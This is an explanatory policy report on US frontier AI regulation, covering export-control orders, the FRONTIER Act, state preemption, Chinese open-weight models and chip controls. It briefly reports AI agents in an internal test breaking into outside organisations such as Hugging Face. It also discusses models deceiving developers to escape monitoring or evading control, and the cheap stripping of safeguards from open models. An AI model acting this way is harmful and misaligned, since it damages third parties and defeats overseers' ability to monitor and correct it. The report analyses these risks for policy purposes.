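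Export lawyers call this kind of document an "is-informed" letter. Most export rules are public and apply to every company, but the department can also privately inform one company that a particular activity needs a licence. According to Just Security, the department has done this fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, and broader public restrictions often follow. These letters suit cases where officials need to stop a shipment quickly. In the Anthropic case, the letter applied to every foreigner in the world. Because the department did not publish it, outside lawyers at first had to guess its legal basis.

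Mayer Brown raises several doubts about that basis. Export law covers "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use some item, and the letter did not identify any item for which the models were needed. The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had said in opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that customers who use software over the internet do not receive an export unless they get the underlying technology or source code. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think it lacks this authority now.

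The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government factual grounds for concern about those services, but it finds no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside. The department has since withdrawn the directive, so a court may never decide these questions.

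The stated danger was foreign, but the order also took a US product away from US customers. No federal law sets out a procedure for recalling a dangerous AI model, so the government used export controls, which were available and fast. This substitute has serious weaknesses. The department did not publish its evidence or say what Anthropic had to fix. Just Security notes speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk in February. The legal argument also depends on access by foreigners, so it would not cover an internal test run entirely by Americans, even though OpenAI's tests have already caused break-ins at outside organisations.

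The government's action against one company's products may have made voluntary requests harder to refuse. Two weeks later, on June 26, another developer said that it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners and had told the government who they were. It was limiting the release at the government's request, though no rule required it to do so.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

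The leading bill in Congress would create a recall power with set procedures. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The model must also do one of the following:

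- give help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The victims do not have to be in the United States.

The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer. Each group in the table also has the duties of the groups above it.

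| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over the past three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety plan; register; pay for a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Over the past three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed organisation to assess risk controls at least every six months |

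A developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests to enter a higher group. A company that spends billions on research but has almost no revenue would therefore stay in the lowest group, no matter how capable its models were.

The yearly audit checks whether a company has followed its own plan. In the six-monthly assessment, an assessor judges whether the plan and safeguards are good enough, which the California law mostly leaves to the company. The assessor must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill gives no formula for weighing, say, medical progress against a small chance of mass death, so two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions. Developers would choose and pay their assessors. The Commerce Department would license assessors and could revoke the licence of any who lost their independence, but the bill would also protect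 assessors from most lawsuits.

Developers would have to report four kinds of critical safety incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on LessWrong, points out that only one of these requires actual harm. The bill also covers models a company uses internally, so it could apply to accidents like OpenAI's. But it does not define "loss of control", and the 72 hours for reporting start only when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI recognised its own agents' role so late that even a prompt report would have come well after the damage.

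Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and to state attorneys general who ask for them. The developer would not have to inform a foreign victim or government. After a breach like the one at Medicare, Australia would still depend on the developer or the US government to inform it.

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it based on new findings. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million per day, and wilful violators could go to prison.

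These safeguards are much stronger than those Anthropic had in June. The bill would also bar federal officials from using any other means to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But a future administration could try to justify another export letter on different grounds, such as espionage, so a court might have to decide the real reason for the order.

The power would apply only to very large dangers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents leading developers have disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The secretary could act before any harm occurred, but would have to show that harm on this scale was a real and imminent possibility. A model that might cause many smaller break-ins could stay in use.

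### From the June draft to the November rewrite

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026. In that draft, CAISI would have run the system with a budget of $100 million a year, compared with $15 million now, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The draft would also have preempted state laws on how companies build models, but the preemption would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it.

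Preemption drew the most opposition. In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, considered the draft the best federal plan so far but thought its preemption made it harmful overall.

The drafters then split the draft into 11 bills and moved the main safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). They cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. They also narrowed the preemption so that it covers only state rules on how developers disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents. Bullock now called the act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in a press release published by Capitol Releases.

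However, the July bill went further than the draft in one respect, because its preemption has no expiry date. It also lacks the draft's ban on retaliation against whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill would let anyone confidentially report a safety incident, but it would not protect employees who did so from being fired.

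On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. According to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), this version would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Her office had not released the full text by November 29.

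Other House members have competing plans. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, wants to require federal charters for all AI companies and approval of high-risk systems before release. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need their charters from Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that her framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear who would need a charter. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI.

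Anthropic has also given members of Congress a draft bill. It would let the Commerce Department stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk on about the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. On November 30, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published a broader outline. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the outline includes risk assessments before training, government authority to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei says that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. A company can reverse that kind of decision, so it can't replace a rule that also binds competitors.

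### One federal standard or stronger state laws?

Industry groups want the same rules in all 50 states. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group of technology companies, argues that states may define AI products differently, and that some states require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. He says the cost of such inconsistencies falls most heavily on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

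CCIA's economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025.

These arguments are stronger for AI law in general than for frontier safety. The FRONTIER Act would leave state rules on protecting minors in place, so it would not resolve the conflict over age checks that Schruers describes. The main duties in California's law do not apply to small businesses. Developers would benefit from a single incident form and deadline, but most of the 131 laws would remain.

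A better argument for federal law is that the effects of a catastrophe would cross state borders. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, opposes broad preemption but agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A federal regulator could also work directly with CAISI's testers and the intelligence agencies, neither of which California can order to examine a model.

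The main argument for state law is that it already exists. Fiefia says states acted because Congress did not, and they can try different approaches for Congress to learn from. State enforcement is also a backup if a federal administration loses interest. The FRONTIER Act keeps part of this benefit by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal duties.

The July bill could also end state duties months before federal ones replace them. Developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their safety plans, and the government would have 180 days to set up the system for incident reports, but the bill sets no later start date for preempting state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets for preemption.

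A federal floor would keep stricter state laws in force during that gap. But companies would still face more than one set of rules, and courts might have to decide whether a law requiring faster reports protects people more than one requiring better audits. Alan Butler, the head of EPIC, suggests that Congress adopt the strongest state protections as the national standard. State and federal rules would then differ less, and states would have less reason to go further. Congress could also avoid the gap by delaying preemption until the federal duties take effect.

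### What the new Congress can change

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. From January 2027 they can decide which bills reach the floor, so Trahan will no longer need a Republican partner to get a House vote. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so even if every Democrat voted together, they would need four Republicans.

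The president can also veto a bill, and Trump opposes binding AI regulation. To override him, a united Democratic Party would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, therefore thinks a strong standalone law will be hard to pass. He sees better prospects for measures with support in both parties, such as protecting model weights from theft, and for attaching AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. He thinks incident reports and whistleblower protection may also win large majorities, but considers the evidence for that weaker.

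The new majorities can investigate without the president's signature. Democrats and outside groups have said their plans cover AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Committees could also subpoena records about the June 12 letter or the unpublished testing framework. They have not agreed on who will lead this work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take over some of their responsibilities.

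States may act sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more state governments. Fiefia, who won a seat in Utah's Senate, plans to reintroduce his frontier safety bill next session.

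## What can the United States do about models built abroad?

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in late July 2026, so the model can no longer be recalled. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Most other US measures have to work through the American agencies, contractors, cloud companies and businesses that use or host the model.

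Restrictions on these lawful users address only part of the danger. A company that runs Kimi K3 may install code with hidden flaws or come to depend on a supplier that later changes its terms, but a criminal may also use the model to attack somebody else. A ban on DeepSeek in American offices would not have prevented the break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China.

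The table lists the main US options, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public testing | Nobody | CAISI publishes results for Chinese models |
| Advisory to users | Nobody | Officials considered one in 2025 and dropped it |
| Disclosure of use | US companies | Officials were discussing it in November |
| Exclusion from government systems and contracts | Agencies and their contractors | In force for DeepSeek |
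| Security and liability duties | US companies that host Chinese models | The White House considered them in 2025 and dropped them |
| Entity List | Anyone who exports controlled items to a listed company | Covers Z.ai; officials have threatened to add others |
| Supply-chain rule | US buyers and sellers of the technology | The Commerce Department drafted rules in 2025; officials killed them |
| Financial sanctions | Americans who deal with the developer | The Treasury has threatened them |

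### Tests, warnings and disclosure

CAISI's tests give buyers figures that don't come from the seller and give defenders some warning of what attackers may be able to do. But the results apply to the version CAISI tested, and businesses often train a downloaded model further. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) therefore advises companies to test the exact model and settings they plan to use. The House committees add that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests do not detect.

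An official warning would put more pressure on buyers. In 2025 the National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House's cyber office considered an advisory that would in practice have discouraged US companies from using Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI did issue a warning about Chinese developers, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which names Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and three others. But its immediate recommendations wouldn't help a hospital decide whether to run Kimi K3, because they are for US AI developers, which it advises to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share information with other companies.

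In November the Treasury and the White House science office discussed making US companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, describes this as a way to "name and shame" companies without imposing new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

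Disclosure would at least give the government more information, since the House committees found that much of the American use of Chinese models is hard to track. But some companies do not know which models they are using. Anysphere built Composer 2, a model in its Cursor programming tool, on a version of Moonshot's Kimi, so a Cursor customer may rely on Moonshot's work without choosing it. A disclosure rule would therefore need to cover suppliers as well as the companies that deal with the public.

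### Government systems and contracts

The US government's strongest restrictions apply to its own computers. On July 24, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, though it did not publish the order until October 20. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, explains that many contractors must now make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied DeepSeek products to the government or used them in contract work. They must report any they find within three business days.

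The civilian order also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's models. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders that are narrower and give no reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

The order can keep government data out of DeepSeek's app, which sends users' requests to the company. Running DeepSeek's weights on an agency's own server poses a different risk, such as insecure code. The weights are also harder to find, because a subcontractor may have bought a renamed derivative from someone else. The order does not cover a contractor's work for private customers.

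Its largest gap is that it names only one developer. Reuters found in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology. Alibaba is on a separate Pentagon list of Chinese military companies and is barred from direct defence contracts from June 30, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Alibaba denies military ties and has threatened to sue. But anyone can download Alibaba's Qwen model for free without a contract, so a contracting ban is poorly suited to restricting its use.

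Some state attorneys general want Congress to ban Chinese models from all government devices and systems, as it did with TikTok. The chairmen of two House committees, both Republicans, want the federal government to extend its restrictions beyond DeepSeek, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also want to remove Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and bar organisations from using federal cybersecurity grants to buy them.

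The chairmen compare Chinese AI to Huawei's telecoms equipment. Congress heard warnings about Huawei in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment from American networks. A model is easier to copy than a radio mast and harder to trace, which supports their case for acting early. But Huawei's equipment carried other people's calls and data, and removing it made those networks safer. Removing Kimi K3 from an airline's chatbot protects the airline and its customers, but hackers can still use the model as easily as before.

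### Duties on the companies that host models

Many users rent access to a large model from a US cloud company or download its weights from a site such as Hugging Face. The government can inspect and fine these companies, so regulating them is the most promising way to control a model that is already public.

In 2025 the White House considered an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. No test can rule out every hidden behaviour in a model's weights, so no company could honestly give that guarantee, and the order would probably have worked as a ban.

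MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, proposes a more practical condition, under which cloud companies and download sites could host a foreign open model only after it had passed an audit. Approved auditors would test all models against a neutral technical body's standards on cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. This would be the closest Washington could come to imposing a release check on Moonshot without Beijing's help.

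It would still miss copies already on private machines and downloads from sites abroad. Testing the original weights also gives little information about a version with its refusals removed. And if the duties are so expensive that hosts drop a model, some customers may run it on their own machines, where no outside company watches for abuse. The rules would therefore work better if they rewarded hosts for adding filters and checking customers' identities, instead of making every host equally liable.

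### The Entity List, supply-chain rules and sanctions

Officials have repeatedly threatened to put Chinese AI developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Z.ai's case suggests that this would not cut off US access to their models, although Axios reports that it effectively would for anyone without a licence. The department listed Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.2 under a standard permissive licence, and the department's own testers at CAISI downloaded it from Hugging Face.

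Listing Moonshot would not make Kimi K3 unavailable, because the list restricts exports to a named company, and an American who downloads the weights is importing technology. The listing would make it harder for Moonshot to buy US technology and might deter US partners. An American engineer could also break export rules by sending Moonshot controlled technical data while asking for help with the model. National Law Review warns that the way a company interacts with a Chinese model can create a risk of breaking those rules.

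A supply-chain rule could do more, because it can bind private American buyers. The Commerce Department has powers over technology from foreign adversaries, and in 2024 it used them to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. In 2025 it circulated draft rules within the administration that would have used the same powers against Chinese open models. Kaspersky's software needed constant updates, so banning them soon made it much less useful. Such a ban would have less effect on a downloaded model, which keeps working without contact with its developer.

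The rule would also need to define a Chinese model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that the boundary between a foreign model and a new domestic one blurs when companies retrain or compress the original. Roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen models, according to National Law Review. A narrow definition would be easy to evade, but a broad one could cover products that American companies have changed substantially.

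Financial sanctions could stop Americans from paying Moonshot for access or a commercial licence. They are less suited to free downloads, which involve no payment. The emergency powers law behind most sanctions also exempts informational materials, and federal courts relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A court might decide that the exemption also covers published weights.

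A supply-chain rule would stop most overt commercial use, since large companies have lawyers and auditors to make sure they comply. It would also heavily burden lawful users and have little direct effect on criminals. A broad ban therefore has a real purpose if the main worry is dependence on China, but is poorly targeted if the main worry is hacking.

### Do US frontier laws reach a Chinese developer?

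California's SB 53 sets its computing threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A common estimate of training operations is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Moonshot's July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 gives 32 billion parameters per token, out of about one trillion in total, and 15.5 trillion tokens of training data. This comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of California's threshold.

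Kimi K3 is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *What will the White House do about China’s new AI models?* (Nusca, 2026). If it uses the same share of them per token as K2 did, N is about 90 billion, and Moonshot would have needed about 185 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, twelve times as many as it used for K2. That seems unlikely. But the formula leaves out later training, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, and California counts that training too. Kimi K3 probably falls below the threshold, though outsiders can't be sure.

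Distillation makes a computing threshold less reliable because it lets a developer reach the same ability with less computing of its own. Moonshot denies that this explains Kimi K3's gains, but the NSA, CISA and FBI say the company used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5. A law based only on computing could therefore cover an American model and miss a Chinese one with similar abilities. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold for its lowest tier and would have the same gap.

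For SB 53's main duties and its fines to apply, a company must also have annual revenue above $500 million. This is hard for outsiders to check for Moonshot because private companies need not publish their accounts, though the stock-market listing it was preparing in July would make its revenue public. Alibaba, with annual revenue of more than $100 billion, clearly passes this test, but California would still have to show that one of Alibaba's models had crossed the computing threshold.

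Suppose Moonshot passed both tests and refused to publish a safety plan. California's attorney general could sue, but would have to convince a court that Moonshot did enough business in the state to fall under its authority. Selling subscriptions to Californians would be stronger evidence of this than posting free weights on a website. If the state won a penalty, it would still have to collect it. Courts generally do not enforce another country's fines, so a Chinese court would be very unlikely to make Moonshot pay.

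The state could instead try to collect from the developer's money or property in the United States. For example, a court might be able to seize what US companies owe Moonshot for commercial licences. Alibaba has more US business at risk than Moonshot. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and paying it would leave the weights online. US frontier laws can add some pressure on a foreign developer that wants American customers, but they give the US government no control over its releases.

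### The dispute over Kimi K3

*Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) describes an April memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, accused Chinese developers of copying US models. The launch of Kimi K3 on July 16 revived the idea of restrictions. Axios's sources said that officials who feared overregulation had blocked the four plans of 2025 (an advisory, duties on hosts, Entity List additions and supply-chain rules). Some of these officials had since left, and security-minded colleagues had gained influence.

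David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, attacked the idea on July 19, writing that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Emil Michael, an under secretary of defence, sided with him in a public quarrel with Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. So officials were divided, and the split was not simply between security and business.

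Within days the administration narrowed its complaint. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kratsios defended open models and ordinary distillation but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of US technology. He accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that did this. The complaint was about how a company had built its model, so it would not justify action against an equally dangerous Chinese model developed without copying another.

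Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir and others urged policymakers in a July 24 letter to preserve access to downloadable models. Nearly 200 startups also objected to broad restrictions. Particle founder Suhail Doshi predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die". These groups have interests of their own, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft rents out the computers, and many startups depend on the models' low prices.

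Anthropic did not sign the letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on July 27 that the company opposed a blanket ban. He favoured keeping lower-risk open models available and requiring stricter tests for those that could cause serious harm. He also wanted tighter chip controls and action against the copying of US models.

Sacks's charge has some support. A single unnamed source close to the administration told Axios that leading developers or their allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, says that Ball had called for government guidance that would make Chinese open models legally riskier to use. However, CEPA also lists OpenAI among the companies behind a public letter defending open models, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he had not discussed a ban with the administration. Amodei's proposals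 would probably help Anthropic against cheaper rivals, but that is separate from whether a model able to write working attacks should go online untested.

In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Entity List additions seemed certain. But by November 18, US officials had taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies, according to NDTV. The DeepSeek orders apply only to government systems and contracts. The most forceful step since the dispute has been the chip rule that took effect on November 19, which targets Chinese developers' future training and does not affect Kimi K3. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures in July, so the risk of retaliation may be one reason for the restraint.

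### Do checks on closed models favour Chinese ones?

According to CEPA, the voluntary August framework gives the government access to closed models 30 days before release. Chinese open models go through no comparable step. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that this could give their developers a "boost".

The framework also exempts American open models, so it distinguishes models by type of release, not by country. The exemption happens to favour China because most of the best open models are Chinese. Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron could also benefit if they become good enough.

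A 30-day delay is also short compared with Chinese models' average lag of about seven months. Even if every US developer waited the full month, customers would usually still get the American model well before a Chinese equivalent. The checks do burden developers in other ways, since developers need staff to work with the testers and the unpublished criteria make it hard to plan a launch.

Usage data do not suggest that the framework started the move to Chinese models. In mid-2026, Chinese models already handled about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. In October, the three most popular models there were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all businesses, and the two figures measure different things, so they cannot show how much effect the framework had. Low prices are a better-supported explanation. According to CEPA, Kimi K3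 cost half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The three-week loss of Anthropic's models in June may also have done more than any test to make customers look for a supplier that cannot cut them off.

The checks therefore put US developers at a disadvantage, but probably a small one as long as the checks stay voluntary and short. Dropping them would save US developers a month, but the government would lose its chance to find a dangerous ability before the public has access to it. A rule like MacCarthy's for hosts would reduce the disadvantage without giving up that chance.

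### Defences that work whoever built the model

A bank needs the same protection against an attack that uses Kimi K3 as against one that uses a stolen American model. Measures that protect the target, or secure the materials an attacker needs, do not depend on whether any government can regulate the model's developer.

The most basic step is to repair software faster. In July, WordPress, which runs about 43% of all websites, fixed two flaws that let an anonymous attacker take over a site. Attackers tried to exploit them within days. WordPress forced its updates onto customers' sites, and Nusca reports that only a fraction of the sites remained at risk, although three in four used affected versions. The updates worked without anyone needing to know who the attackers were or whether they used AI.

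Many systems have no supplier that can send a fix to every machine overnight. Some hospital and factory equipment can't be shut down for an update, and older products may no longer get updates. Fixing software also doesn't keep out someone with a stolen password. According to Uren, a hacker who wiped Romania's land registry in July got in with valid login details, then destroyed the backups. Backups that the hacker couldn't reach would have helped more than any software update.

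Early access to strong models lets defenders look for flaws before attackers do. Anthropic's Glasswing programme and OpenAI's Daybreak give leading security firms and researchers access to models with advanced cyber abilities. Uren's newsletter links these programmes to a surge in reported flaws in Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet. Linux developers disclosed 442 flaws in three days in July. AI tools probably found many of them, though nobody has confirmed it.

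The number of flaws found does not measure how many attacks the programmes prevented, because each flaw must still be repaired and every operator must install the repair. If models find flaws faster than people can repair them, early access will produce a long list of known weaknesses that attackers can also read. Public money for the volunteers who maintain widely used software could therefore matter as much as access to the models.

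These programmes also need to reach ordinary victims quickly. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading US models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender's samples of attack code from an attacker's. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own machines and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A ban on Chinese models would have prevented this. US developers could reduce the need for Chinese models by approving incident-response teams in advance, or by offering an open model that is as good at the task.

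The most useful check against biological threats comes when someone orders DNA. A model may explain how to make a dangerous virus or toxin, but most people would have to buy some of the genetic material from a company. Before shipping, the company can compare the order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening works equally well whether the instructions came from a US model such as Claude, a Chinese model such as Kimi, or a textbook.

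AI can also help people avoid the screening. In an October 2025 study in *Science*, Microsoft researchers used AI tools to redesign harmful proteins and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After an update, the software caught about 97% of those most likely to work. The test was done on computers, so it did not establish whether the redesigned proteins would be harmful. Screening also has to cover nearly every supplier, including those abroad, because a buyer refused by one company can try another. Laboratories that make DNA on their own machines can avoid the check altogether.

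Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the first appearance of a new AI ability and its wide availability. She has proposed that governments assume the ability will spread and use this time to repair systems, train defenders and improve checks such as DNA screening.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview suggests how short the buffer can be. The model's hacking abilities became known in April 2026, and Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release. According to the House committees, a US developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well. That five-month buffer is in line with UK AISI's estimate for open models generally. The claim comes from a competitor of Z.ai and covers one skill, so Z.ai may still have been further behind on long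 attacks against whole networks. The committees argue that nobody can now rely on a six-month lead in cybersecurity, and estimate that removing an open model's safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing.

Five months is enough time to repair a popular web browser, but not to replace a water company's control systems. Defenders have even less time if a developer uses a new model internally without telling them what it can do. Early warnings from US developers would therefore help defend against foreign models too. Better protection of US model weights would also help, because a thief who published them would end the buffer immediately.

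Washington may also be able to lengthen the buffer. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad, and that a person familiar with its operations estimated that its next flagship, Kimi K4, could be delayed until around mid-2027. The effect of the November chip rule is still uncertain. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some data centres already serving Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to obtain permission to continue, and that the Commerce Department will decide case by case.

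## Can controls on chips, computing and model outputs slow developers abroad?

The United States cannot order a Chinese company to stop training a model, but it can restrict the company's access to advanced chips, computing time rented in other countries and the answers of US models. It has controlled exports of these chips since 2022 but did not openly begin to restrict rented computing until November 2026. It has no similar licensing system for ordinary model answers, so US developers mostly have to protect those themselves.

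### How US law follows a chip abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, lists goods and technology that need a licence. A company that wants to sell a listed AI chip to China must apply to BIS, which can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. A company in Malaysia that has such a chip also needs a licence to send it on to China or, in some cases, to pass it to another company inside Malaysia.

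Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, so a rule limited to goods made in the United States would miss them. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that such rules cover foreign-made goods, even those with no US parts, if US software, technology or essential factory equipment directly produced them. Advanced chipmaking depends heavily on American design software and machines, so the rule covers many advanced chips made abroad.

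BIS also applies a headquarters test, under which a company needs a licence if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever it wants to use the chips. BIS (2026) reminded exporters of this in May. Alibaba therefore can't avoid the requirement by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

### From the 2022 controls to the H200 decision

The US introduced its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. Until then, its policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in key technologies. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the aim was now "as large of a lead as possible", according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022). Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes how, a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to less powerful chips and required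 licences for exports to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through them to China.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled the chips worldwide. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes the rule's three groups of countries. Buyers from 18 allies could buy unlimited chips, and BIS would normally refuse buyers from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Every other country had a default allowance equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

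Chinese companies could still rent computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and many data centres there served customers in China. Renting appeared to be legal because the customer received the results of the computing, not the chip.

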